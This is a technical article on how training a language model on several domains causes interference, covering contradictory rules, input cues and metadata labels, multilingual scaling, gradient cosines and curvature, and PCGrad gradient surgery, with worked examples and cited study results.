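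Earlier studies usually compared the correct solution with a single wrong one, which biases the result toward the correct solution. If there are ten possible errors, a model can put half of its probability on errors and still give each one only a twentieth. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, even though it is no more probable than all the errors combined. In a test with 3.5-million-weight models, the correct solution was more probable than the wrong one in 47% of pairs with one false rule and 79% with two, but its share of the total probability stayed at 48%.

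| Weights | One false rule | One false rule, equal lengths | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 43.5% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 45.8% | 48.3% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 46.4% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 48.8% | 49.3% | 59.0% |

With one consistent false rule, the models stayed slightly below an even split at every size. The false solutions were 0.58 tokens shorter on average, and restricting the comparison to solutions of equal length removed about half the gap.

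These departures from 50% would add very little loss. A predictor with a share s on every problem has a loss −½ ln(4s(1 − s)) higher than the even split, which is 0.009 nats at 43.5% and 0.0003 at 48.8%. The loss is almost flat near the even split, so training pushes the share only weakly toward exactly 50%. But the table contains averages, and strong preferences in opposite directions on different problems can also average to nearly 50%, with a much higher loss. The results show that the models had no overall preference for the truth, but not that each prediction was close to ideal.

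The pattern also held for other models and texts. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, trained on a larger collection in which half of the texts followed the false rule, had shares of 49.3% to 50.7% on new problems of equal length. When Krestnikov consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs (every "France" with "Japan", for example), models gave the true version a higher probability in 46% to 49% of pairs. Uneven mixes shifted the result towards the more common version. A 3.5-million-weight model gave the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were. The Wikipedia and uneven-mix percentages count how often one version was more probable and don't measure by how much.

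With random errors, the largest models favoured the correct solution. A model would have to memorise an arbitrary error for each problem to match the frequencies in its training data. The smaller models had low shares because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never occurred, not because they favoured errors. In a similar test with no false solutions in training, where the ideal score is 100%, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

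The models' preference for correct solutions depended more on whether they could predict the error from the problem than on which set of solutions had the shorter description. Krestnikov had first suspected description length, but withdrew that explanation after control experiments. In one experiment, a wrong product differed from the right one by one of ten amounts. When one visible digit determined the amount, models with 474 million weights gave the correct solution 43.4% of the probability, against 54.9% when the errors were random. Even so, the correct solution got 65.1% when compared only with the wrong one that the digit selected. Krestnikov couldn't determine whether the models had moved towards the false rule or had become less certain of the right answer.

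The false rule that corrupts only the first multiplication, by adding a fixed number to the product, doesn't fit the pattern. The correct solution got 62.6%, 63.0%, 57.5% and 55.6% at the four sizes, from smallest to largest. Only one false solution is possible and the lengths match, so neither of the known distortions explains the result, and Krestnikov offers no other explanation. A 63% share on every problem would raise the loss by only 0.035 nats over an even split, so a preference that is clear in the shares would be hard to see in the loss.

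## When can one network hold both rules at no cost?

A cue removes a contradiction by making the two domains' inputs different. If every counting sequence begins with the word "up" or "down", the data follow one rule with two cases, which a single function can fit exactly. Each input then comes from only one domain, so the loss of 0.693 nats per sequence that was unavoidable without the cue also disappears.

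A particular network may still fail to learn both rules fully. It has to detect the cue, which may be many tokens earlier. It also has to represent the same token differently under each rule, so that training on one rule doesn't undo the other, and it needs enough weights for both.

### One attention head solves the counting task

The counting data contain no label, but from the third token on, the earlier tokens show the direction. An attention head can copy the previous token to the current position, so the network bases its scores on two tokens. Simple weights are then enough. The latest token adds 12 to the score of each of its two neighbours on the circle, and the token before it subtracts 12 from its own score.

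After "40, 41", the latest token raises the logits of 40 and 42 to 12, and the previous token lowers the logit of 40 back to 0. The other 98 tokens also have logits of 0, so softmax gives 42 a probability of 0.9994. After "42, 41", the same weights give 40 that probability. After only one token, nothing cancels either neighbour, so each gets a probability of almost exactly one half. The total loss over all tokens after the first is 0.698 nats, compared with 0.693 for the ideal predictor and 6.24 for a predictor that ignores the history.

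These weights encode one rule, "move to the neighbour that did not come just before", which holds in both domains. They never compute the direction of counting. Two rules that contradict each other when the input is one token can be a single rule when the input is two tokens.

Training can find such a solution because the two domains' gradients no longer cancel. If the two tokens occupy separate halves of the hidden vector, the vectors for "40, 41" and "42, 41" have a cosine of 0.5, which is the case worked out earlier.

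A label such as "up" is harder to use than the previous token. Suppose the label only adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the latest token is. To count up, the network must score the latest token's upper neighbour above its lower neighbour, and to count down it must do the reverse. But the label can't change the average difference between these two scores over all 100 latest tokens, because every token is an upper neighbour once and a lower neighbour once, so the added amounts cancel. The label must therefore change how the network processes the latest token, which takes a nonlinear step. Transformers have such steps in every layer, but a network that can't combine a cue with the rest of its input can't use the cue.

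The solution above reserves a separate entry for each of the 100 tokens, but two entries per token can be enough. Represent token x by its position on a circle, e(x) = (cos ωx, sin ωx), with ω = 2π/100. In both domains,

e(next) = 2 cos ω · e(latest) − e(previous),

which locates every token from the third onwards. The price is precision. Neighbouring tokens have almost identical positions, so the network must multiply its scores by about 3,500 to bring the loss down to 0.002 nats. With a separate entry for every token, a factor of about 11 is enough.

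*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a multilingual representation has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to keep its quality. It also measures a decline in quality as languages are added, which varies with the data, the amount of training and the evaluation method. Trained networks evidently don't use their capacity as efficiently as the theory allows.

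### Training on two answer conventions, with and without a cue

Chen and colleagues' experiments with answers in numerals and words show how a cue affects a trained language model. The researchers compared interleaved training, which shuffled two random halves of the problems together, with blocked training, which finished one half before starting the other. Both schedules used the same data in the same amounts.

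They graded every model under both conventions and calculated two measures. One is the share of correct answers that follow the convention taught last in blocked training. The other is capability, the sum of the accuracies under the two conventions. The table shows each measure for interleaved training minus its value for blocked training, averaged over eight repetitions.

| Training data | Change in share | Change in capability |
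|---|---|---|
| Numerals in both halves (control) | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Numerals in one half, words in the other | −0.268 | +0.002 |
| Half the answers one too high | −0.443 | −0.005 |
| Conflict with the convention written into the input | −0.001 | 0.000 |

No change in capability exceeded the noise threshold of 0.019. The training schedule determined which convention the models used but had almost no effect on how many problems they solved. In the version with answers one too high, the second convention's share was 0.04 after training on only the first half, 0.41 after interleaved training and 0.87 after blocked training.

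Testing on the last convention could favour the models that saw it last, so Chen and colleagues rescored each problem under whichever convention gave the higher accuracy. With numerals and words, the advantage of blocked training shrank from 0.099 to 0.008, which is within the noise. With answers one too high, an advantage of 0.089 remained. Because the total number of correct answers hardly changed, they attribute this remaining advantage to interleaved models dividing their four attempts at a problem between the conventions.

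When the halves instead taught different skills, such as algebra and geometry, interleaving them raised the summed accuracy by 0.048 over blocked training. About three quarters of this gain came from the skill that blocked training taught first and later partly overwrote.

Chen and colleagues explain the shift between conventions with a linear model trained by gradient descent. Suppose one weight should be 7 for domain A and 8 for domain B, and the loss is the squared error. Interleaved training on n_A and n_B examples settles at the weighted average,

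(7n_A + 8n_B)/(n_A + n_B),

which is 7.5 for equal amounts. Blocked training that ends with domain B settles at 8. On domain B, interleaving therefore has an extra loss of

[n_A/(n_A + n_B) × (8 − 7)]² = 0.25.

Their general formula has the same form, with vectors in place of the two numbers. It correctly predicts that blocked training does better on the last domain. But blocked training fits only the last domain. Its loss on domain A is 1, so its average loss over both domains is 0.5, twice that of the compromise.

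The model describes averaging over long stretches of training. In one test, Chen and colleagues alternated blocks from the two halves, with block lengths ranging from 1 to 27 training steps. The share of the second convention stayed between 0.41 and 0.45, close to the fully shuffled result. It reached 0.49 when each half formed one continuous block per pass through the data, and 0.87 only when the halves were completely separated.

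The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. It assumes that the network's internal features barely change, but measurements showed that they changed during ordinary fine-tuning. Six of the paper's quantitative predictions failed, most of them about where an effect would appear. The experimental result is more reliable. The advantage of blocked training was 0.099 in the original experiment, 0.126 and 0.083 in two repetitions with new random splits, and 0.118 when the conflict was between Roman and Arabic numerals. All of these experiments used constructed conflicts in competition mathematics.

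The result with the cue shows only that the choice between two schedules for training one model stopped mattering once the input named the convention. Showing that sharing the weights didn't worsen performance on either convention would require a comparison with two separately trained models.

### Labels that are missing at test time

Developers can supply cues on a large scale by putting each document's source, such as its web address, before its text during pretraining, a technique called metadata conditioning. But users rarely supply such a label when they use the model, a problem that the fine-tuning experiments don't address.

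In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this on artificial text. They generated each sequence from one of 32 grammars, formed by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Depending on the run, labels showed the choices made at zero, one, three or all five levels. Half of the training sequences carried these labels, and the other half had blanks in their place.

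The models trained with labels had a substantially lower loss when labels were present at test time, but the models' losses did not differ significantly when labels were absent. Their ability to complete unlabeled sequences did differ, depending on the length of the prompt. The table shows how often the completed sequence followed the combined rules of all the grammars.

| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
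|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Labels at one or three levels brought a gain of a few points on long prompts, but labels at three or more levels caused a near-total failure on five-token prompts. To find out why, Higuchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read the choice of rules from the network's hidden vectors. After five tokens, the classifiers were near chance for models trained with three or five levels of labels, but did much better for models trained without labels. Most of the gap had closed by 50 or 100 tokens.

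Their explanation divides the prediction into two tasks. With j for the grammar, x for the prompt and y for the continuation,

p(y | x) = Σ_j p(j | x) · p(y | x, j).

The first factor identifies the grammar from the prompt, and the second applies it. A label makes the second easier to learn, but the network no longer has to learn the first. A network trained with labels can therefore learn all the rules and still fail to identify which one applies when a prompt has no label.

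This failure does not show up in the next-token loss. At token position 5, the loss was 0.8867 without labels in training and 0.8866 with labels at all five levels. The completion test is stricter because the model continues from its own output, and one ungrammatical token makes the whole sequence ungrammatical.

Results on natural text are more favourable, but they concern the speed of learning. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), models trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. Quality scores and broad labels for topic and format brought no noticeable gain. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that labels generated from a document's contents, such as "Technology leader biography", worked about as well as web addresses. How specific the labels are may explain the difference, since *Beyond URLs*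 (2025) found that fine-grained labels sped up learning but coarse ones did not.

A label can help even if it is meaningless, just by marking which documents belong together. When meaningless strings replaced the web addresses, the benchmark score stayed at 56.7. These experiments used ordinary web text, where contradictions are rare, so they don't show how much labels would help with domains that contradict each other.

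### Does interference shrink as networks grow?

Making a network larger doesn't resolve a contradiction when the input has no cue to which rule applies. Krestnikov's models stayed near an even split at every size when the false rule was consistent. In the experiments with numerals and words, the advantage of blocked training on the last convention grew with size within the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.026 for a model with 3 billion weights to 0.099 with 7 billion and 0.204 with 14 billion. The increase partly reflects how well the models could learn the task. The smallest model got 4.6% right even when trained only on answers in words. A model with 8 billion weights from the newer Qwen3 family did about as poorly, at 5.2%, but showed an advantage of 0.088.

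When the input does contain a cue, a larger network may have room for both rules. Multilingual training is the main test case. A few words usually reveal the language of a text, so unavoidable uncertainty about which language applies can explain little of the loss from adding languages. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), Conneau and colleagues found in 2020 that a model of fixed size eventually gets worse at well-resourced languages as developers add more languages. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Some of the later evidence came from very small models, with 45 million or 85 million weights.

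In the formula fitted by Longpre and colleagues, the capacity term is divided by N^α, where N is the number of weights, so the penalty should shrink as the network grows. Their reported figures imply an α of about 0.45, which means a network with ten times the weights would have about a third of the extra loss from limited capacity. They also measured a smaller penalty in larger models, and found that adding weights reduced it more than adding training tokens did.

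Training one network to cover four times as many languages at the same loss takes about 3.8 times the compute and 1.4 times the weights. Four separate networks of the original size, each covering a quarter of the languages, would together take 4 times the compute and 4 times the weights, so the joint network saves many weights but little compute.

The newest measurements come from Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained models on 1, 12, 50 or 200 languages, varying the number of weights active for each token (from 93 million to 590 million) and the number of experts, which are alternative blocks of weights within each layer. A router sends each token to one expert per layer, so adding experts increases the stored weights with little extra computation per token.

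Dag and colleagues measured interference by comparing the loss on 12 languages after training on only those 12 with the loss after training on 200 languages that included them. Each of the 12 had the same number of training tokens in both cases.

| Experts per layer | Extra loss from expanding to 200 languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary network) | 0.0796 |
| 4 | 0.0648 |
| 16 | 0.0321 |
| 32 | 0.0135 |

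With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller. The models stored 7 to 16 times as many weights as the corresponding ordinary networks. In three repetitions at one size, the reduction was 84%, 83% and 66%. More active weights also reduced the penalty but required more computation. The benefit was less consistent on benchmarks. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, extra experts raised accuracy less with 200 languages than with 12.

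The penalty also depended on how long training lasted. At the largest size, the model trained on 200 languages at first did better on the 12 shared languages than the model trained on those alone, but it fell behind as training continued. With 32 experts, this reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute. A short training run may therefore end before interference appears.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found hardly any penalty in a larger model. They trained models with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When those languages appeared in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 both with 25 and with 400. When rare languages got a larger share, the English loss rose from 2.675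 to 2.707.

Using the natural proportions is a mild test, because rare languages then supply little of the training text. The rise of 0.032 when rare languages had larger shares is more comparable to the rise of 0.0796 in ordinary networks with at most 590 million weights, because both studies increased the number of languages about 16-fold and boosted rare languages in a similar way. The smaller rise in the larger model fits the scaling formula, though the studies used different data and one measured only English.

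Foroutan and colleagues instead attribute the rise mainly to noisy text in rare languages, which oversampling makes more common. *UberWeb* (2026) supports this view, finding that cleaning the data separately for each language improved performance. But better data would help a network of any size, so this finding doesn't rule out a shortage of capacity. The experiments with more experts are stronger evidence for a capacity effect, because the penalty fell while the languages and the number of tokens for each stayed the same.

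The same pattern appears at a later stage of training. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) trained existing language models further on mathematics and on calling software functions, in a growing number of languages. Performance generally improved or stayed level. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, whose function calling improved with the first few languages and then got worse. Models of the same family with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights showed no such decline.

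Some languages can get worse even when the average stays the same. In one scenario, Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages and used 1.92 times the compute to restore the average loss on the original 50, but 32 of those 50 were still worse off than before. A configuration that restored all 50 took 2.32 times the compute.

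## Do the gradients of real domains conflict, and does conflict predict damage?

In the counting example, the two domains' gradients end up exactly opposed. For the domains that developers mix in practice, such as web pages and books or mathematics and question answering, researchers usually measure gradient cosines close to zero. A cosine near zero does not rule out damage, as several networks have become much worse at one domain while the cosine stayed in that range.

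### Why a cosine near zero is the default

To measure conflict, researchers pause training, compute the gradient on a batch from each of two domains with the same weights, and take the cosine between the two gradients. They can do this for the whole network or for one module, such as an attention layer.

Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we choose one direction at random and rotate the axes so that the other is the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine has a size of about 1/√d. That is 0.1 for a network with 100 weights and 0.000016 for one with 4 billion.

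Half of these random cosines are negative, so counting negative cosines would indicate conflict about 50% of the time between unrelated domains. *MorphAct* (2026), a study of robot control, reports the size of the negative cosines as well as their frequency.

Sampling noise pushes measured cosines further towards zero. Suppose the noise in each batch gradient has nine times the squared length of the true gradient. The noise in one batch is nearly perpendicular to the other batch's gradient, so it leaves the inner product almost unchanged, but it makes each gradient √10 times as long. A true cosine of −0.5 is then measured as −0.05. Comparing two batches from the same domain shows how large this effect is. Their true cosine is 1, so a measured value of 0.1 would mean that noise had shrunk the cosine tenfold.

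A whole-network cosine is a weighted sum of the module cosines, so it can also hide agreement in one module and conflict in another. If two modules have gradients of equal length and cosines of +0.4 and −0.4, the whole-network cosine is zero. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that the frequency and size of conflicts vary substantially between modules when a language model learns several domains.

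### Little conflict in pretraining

*PiKE* tracked cosines while training two language models from scratch. One had 1 billion weights and learned from web text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The other had 750 million and learned from six kinds of English text: web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news. The cosine between languages seldom fell below −0.1 and was highest for related languages such as English and German. The cosine between kinds of English text was mostly positive. In both models the cosines started high and fell during training, as in the counting example.

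Given these results, a method that acts only on conflicting gradients has little to change. PCGrad, which changes gradients only when their cosine is negative, performed about as well as plain mixing in a test on models with 270 million weights. It also had to store a separate gradient for each domain.

The domains still had to share the training batch, however. The paper's method adjusts each domain's share during training. In a model with 1 billion weights trained on English, Hindi and German, the method lowered the English loss by 0.16 nats compared with equal shares, but raised the Hindi loss by 0.18 and the German loss by 0.40. Average accuracy on a test of common-sense reasoning rose from 27.5% to 28.7%, mostly because of English. A developer can therefore face a trade-off between domains whose gradients hardly conflict.

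*PiKE* also gives a formal definition of conflict that is stricter than a negative cosine. It compares each domain's gradient with the sum of all the gradients. With two domains, the sum opposes domain A only if

cosine < −(length of A's gradient) / (length of B's gradient).

Two gradients of equal length cannot meet this condition, even when they cancel completely, as in the counting example. The reported cosines are therefore more informative than the statement that conflicts are rare. But they come from ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about contradictory domains.

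### Maths got worse while the cosine stayed near zero

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) studied a later stage of training, in which a finished language model learns particular skills. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which has 4 billion weights, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each task several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model learned code first, then maths, question answering and creative writing, with 5,120 examples of each. They also trained four specialists from the same base model, and a joint model on equal shares of all four domains.

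| Model | Maths | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Each domain's specialist | 66.84 | 52.67 | 63.31 | 86.24 |
| After code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| After maths | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| After question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| After writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| After more maths | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |
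| Joint training | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 |

The maths stage added 6.86 points to the maths score, and the question-answering stage removed 6.59 of them. The writing stage removed another 2.24 points, leaving the maths score at 57.66. The code score hardly changed during these last two stages.

The whole-model cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout training. The gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and consistently agreed in others, most clearly for this pair of domains. But even the module cosines were small, and Ding and colleagues treat them only as a hint about where the interference occurs. They measured these cosines during joint training, whereas the large drop in maths occurred when the domains were trained one after another, so the experiment doesn't show what the cosine was during that drop.

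To find the interference, Ding and colleagues looked at which parts of the network each domain changed and used. Each specialist left 77% to 89% of the weights almost unchanged from the base model. In every layer, they selected the 10% of neurons that changed most in each specialist. For each pair of domains, they divided the number of neurons in both selections by the number in at least one. This overlap was below 0.19 for every pair. When they instead selected the 10% of neurons most active on each domain, maths and question answering had an overlap of 0.515, while writing had only 0.263 to 0.296 with the other domains.

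On their account, two domains can change mostly different neurons and still interfere, because both rely on many of the same neurons when the model runs. The two overlaps do differ, but by less than the scores suggest. Two random selections of 10% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.05. At 0.19, two domains would share about a third of their most-changed neurons, and at 0.515 they share about two thirds of their most active ones.

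Among neurons that two domains both changed strongly, training on code and training on maths mostly moved the weights in similar directions, which fits the large gain in maths from training on code. Training on maths and training on question answering moved them in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

Ding and colleagues ran a more direct test, undoing part of the question-answering stage without further training. They selected neurons that were active in both domains, had changed a lot during that stage, and had moved against the direction of the maths training. Resetting the selected 1.3% of units recovered 20.4% of the lost maths score, while resetting a random 1.3% recovered none. Resetting a 9.8% selection that included attention weights recovered 57.4% and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points. The choice of neurons seems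 to be flexible, since ranking them by activity alone recovered the same 20.4% when the number reset in each layer stayed the same.

Retraining on maths alone raised the final model's score from 57.66 to 66.04. The selected checkpoint came after 135 steps, compared with 180 for the original maths stage, although Ding and colleagues call the retraining a short refresh. Afterwards, the model was within 1.7 points of all four specialists. One set of weights could therefore hold nearly all of the four skills, so most of the damage to maths came from the course of training and not from a contradiction or a lack of capacity. These are single training runs, and small differences between scores may be chance. In a repeat with a model from the Phi family, maths followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale, falling from 48.14 to 47.56 and then recovering to 48.76.

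### How perpendicular gradients can do harm

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but a training step moves the weights some distance away, where the slope may be different. Suppose training on domain B moves the weights by δ. Ding and colleagues write the resulting change in domain A's loss as

change in L_A = g_A · δ + ½ δᵀ H̄ δ.

The first-order term, g_A · δ, is the change in A's loss predicted from its gradient at the starting point. The second term depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes along the step. H̄ is a weighted average of the loss's second derivatives between the old and new weights. In plain gradient descent, a single step on B has δ = −η g_B, where η is the step size, so perpendicular gradients make the first term zero but not necessarily the second.

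An example with two weights, x and y, shows how large the second term can be. Let

L_A = ½(x² + 100y²) and L_B = ½(y − 1)².

At x = 1 and y = 0, both losses are 0.5. Domain A's gradient is (1, 0) and domain B's is (0, −1), so their cosine is zero. A step of size 0.1 on domain B moves y to 0.1. Domain B's loss falls to 0.405, but domain A's doubles to 1.0. If the curvature of domain A's loss in the y direction were 1 instead of 100, the same step would have raised that loss by only 0.005.

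The two domains conflict over y because A's loss is lowest at y = 0 and B's at y = 1. The cosine doesn't show this conflict before the step because y is already at A's best value, where A's slope in that direction is zero. It shows the conflict only after the step has done the damage, when A's gradient is (1, 10), B's is (0, −0.9), and the cosine is −0.995. The same problem can arise whenever a network has finished learning one domain and starts on another, because the first domain's gradient is then close to zero and its measured direction may be mostly noise.

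Curvature can also make the damage unequal. In the example, moving y from 0 to 1 for domain B raises A's loss by 50, while moving it back to 0 for domain A raises B's loss by only 0.5. A cosine is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference. Ding and colleagues observed such a difference when they reversed the order of two domains. Training on maths after question answering removed only 0.31 of the 2.67 points gained from question answering, whereas training on question answering after maths had removed nearly all the gain from maths.

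High curvature may also explain why maths recovered. The slope is steepest in the directions that did the most damage, so retraining reverses those changes fastest. In the example, one step of size 0.01 on domain A brings y from 1 back to 0 but moves x only from 1 to 0.99. That step also undoes everything domain B learned. The question-answering score did not fall during the maths refresh, which suggests that most of its gain came from changes in directions that affected maths less.

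The evidence that curvature causes the damage is incomplete. At the end of the maths stage, the maths loss had 4.5 times as much curvature along the changes that Ding and colleagues later reversed as along random changes spread over the layers in the same way. At the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the reversed changes was negative. The formula uses the average curvature over the whole path between these two points, but they did not measure it, so the share of the damage that comes from curvature is unknown.

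Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, tested more directly whether cosines predict damage. They gave a 4-billion-weight model one training step on maths and then one on chat, and measured the harm to separate maths problems. The cosine was positive in 9 of 16 repetitions, yet some of these showed substantial damage. The rank correlation between cosine and damage was −0.19 for the global measure and −0.22 for a measure by module. Both correlations are negative, as expected if conflict does harm, but weak.

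A different measure did better, with a correlation of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69), though the wide interval makes its advantage uncertain. It is how much the second step raises the probability of tokens that the first step had just made less likely. Each gradient came from only two prompts with four responses each, and covered the last layer block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the weights. Some of the cosine's weakness as a predictor may therefore be sampling noise.

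### Gradients computed on different inputs

Gradient cosines are also harder to interpret when the two domains contain different inputs. As shown earlier, the cosine on the output weights depends on both the errors and the similarity of the hidden vectors. A value near zero can therefore mean that the domains' errors are unrelated, or only that the network represents their inputs differently.

Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, tested this with small networks that predict properties of molecules. One of their datasets, SIDER, labels each of 1,427 drugs for the same 27 kinds of side effect. For each of the 351 pairs of side effects, they compared the cosine between their gradients with the correlation between their labels. The two measures had a correlation of 0.94.

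They then kept the tasks the same but computed the gradients on sets of drugs that overlapped less and less. When two tasks shared less than 30% of their drugs, the agreement fell below 0.25 and was statistically indistinguishable from noise. When they shared more than 40%, it was consistently above 0.65. Because only the overlap changed, the test shows that different inputs alone can make cosines uninformative.

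Zhang and Cheng go further and argue that gradients from entirely separate inputs carry no information about how the tasks are related, but a simple example shows that this is too strong. Suppose a model predicts y = wx, and the correct output is x in domain A, where the inputs are even numbers, and −x in domain B, where they are odd. The domains share no inputs, but their gradients point in opposite directions for any w between −1 and 1, because the same w applies to even and odd numbers. One of their own datasets, which covers 21 enzymes called kinases, is also an apparent exception. The agreement was 0.67 although pairs of kinases shared only about 20% of their compounds on average. They attribute this to the pairs that shared more compounds, up to 60%.

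With enough shared inputs, the cosine did predict whether joint training would help, and its correlation with the benefit was 0.71. Pairs with a cosine above 0.05 gained 2.3% on average from joint training, and pairs below 0.02 lost 1.8%. This is the best evidence here that the cosine predicts the effect of joint training, but it comes from small networks trained on molecular data, and the 30% threshold may not carry over to language models.

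Different domains of text rarely share whole inputs, so the near-zero cosines between maths and question answering are hard to interpret. Contradictory domains share inputs, which allows a better test. A researcher can compute the gradient for one maths problem with the answer 3/4, compute it again with 0.75, and take the cosine between the two. Even this cosine can look harmless early in training, as it does in the counting example.

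### Comparing each domain with a specialist

The cosine between two domains' gradients can show whether a very small step on one domain would raise or lower the other's loss at that moment. This works only if the optimiser follows the plain gradient, which the common Adam optimiser does not. The cosine also leaves out the gradients' lengths, which affect how much the loss changes. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that conflict has a predictable negative effect on training, but no clear link to how well the network later performs on new examples of the task.

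*MorphAct* used a more direct test. Starting from one saved network, it applied a single real update from one task and measured the change in another task's loss. This captures the effects of curvature and the optimiser, but only for one step.

The relevant measure of damage over a whole training run is the negative transfer gap on each domain. The baseline is a specialist of the same size, trained on the same data from that domain for the same number of updates. If the amounts of data differ, the comparison can be badly misleading. Ding and colleagues, for example, saved the best checkpoint of each joint and specialist run, and the joint model's came after 1,035 steps. Each domain filled a quarter of every batch, so by then the joint model had seen the equivalent of about 259 full batches from each domain.

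| | Maths | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint score minus specialist score | −2.04 | −4.06 | −1.20 | +0.73 |
| Full batches seen by the specialist | 525 | 600 | 705 | 120 |
| Equivalent seen by the joint model | 259 | 259 | 259 | 259 |

The joint model did worse than the specialist in the three domains where it had seen less data, and better in the one where it had seen more. Interference may have contributed to these gaps, but this comparison can't separate its effect from that of the difference in data.

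Chowdhury, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Not Enough*, included a control that can separate interference from the effect of seeing less code. They fine-tuned small adapters, sets of extra weights added to a frozen language model, on a fixed total of 2,000 examples. The loss on new code was 3.35 nats after training on code alone and 3.70 after training on half code and half maths. The mixed run contained half as much code, so they also trained on that half by itself, matching the number of code updates, and the loss was 3.57 nats. About 0.22 of the 0.35-nat increase therefore came from seeing less code, and the remaining 0.13 is consistent with interference.

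When they mixed code with biomedical text in another model, the code loss rose by about 1 nat, although the average cosine between the gradients was only −0.002. They did not report a matched control for this pair. They interpret the nearly perpendicular gradients as a sign that the domains compete inside the adapter, but unrelated gradients would be nearly perpendicular even without competition.

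A data imbalance between domains can also cause damage that looks like conflict. In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) trained one network to predict several properties of alloys, with 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity but only 800 of hardness. The average cosine between the gradients of these two tasks was −0.0002. A network trained on hardness alone explained 83% of the variation in hardness, while the standard joint network explained 72%. In a further experiment that varied the amount of resistivity data, the joint network explained 67% with all of it, 87% with 5,000 measurements and 83% with 1,000. Reducing the resistivity data therefore removed most of the damage without changing the tasks or how the network shared its weights.

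If the domains contradict each other and no cue distinguishes them, even a well-matched comparison includes the unavoidable loss, which is 0.693 nats per sequence in the counting example. Only a gap larger than this loss suggests a problem with capacity or training.

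## What can gradient surgery repair?

If a joint network performs worse than the specialists by more than the unavoidable loss, training may cause part of the gap. Gradient surgery is meant to fix that part. It changes the domains' gradients before the optimiser combines them, so that they oppose each other less. It adds no weights to the network and no cue to the input, so it can't relieve a shortage of capacity or indicate which of two contradictory rules applies.

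### PCGrad step by step

The best-known method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020. Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each domain on the current batch.
2. Compare each domain's gradient g_i with the others in random order. Wherever its inner product with another domain's gradient g_j is negative, replace g_i with g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j.
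3. Add up the resulting gradients and pass the sum to the optimiser.

When g_i conflicts with g_j, gradient surgery removes the part of g_i that points against g_j, leaving a vector perpendicular to g_j. It doesn't change gradients that don't conflict.

Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their inner product is −0.6, so they conflict. The projected gradients are

g₁ + 0.6 g₂ = (0.64, 0.48) and g₂ + 0.6 g₁ = (0, 0.8),

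and their sum is (0.64, 1.28). The plain sum of the original gradients is (0.4, 0.8). PCGrad's update is exactly 1.6 times as long and points in the same direction, so on this example the surgery has only increased the step size.

### Why PCGrad only reweights the gradients

This result is not a coincidence. For two conflicting gradients with cosine c, adding the two projections gives

PCGrad update = (1 + |c| · |g₂|/|g₁|) g₁ + (1 + |c| · |g₁|/|g₂|) g₂.

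PCGrad therefore applies a weighted sum of the original gradients and recalculates the weights at every step. When the gradients have equal lengths, both weights are 1 + |c|, so the update is the plain sum multiplied by a number between 1 and 2. The Adam optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, so it would cancel this factor if it were constant.

With more than two domains, each projection adds a positive multiple of another domain's original gradient, so the result is still a weighted sum in which every weight is at least 1. The weights can now differ even if all the gradients have the same length. For example, if two of three equally long gradients have a cosine of −0.5 with each other and the third is perpendicular to both, the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the update points in a different direction from the plain sum.

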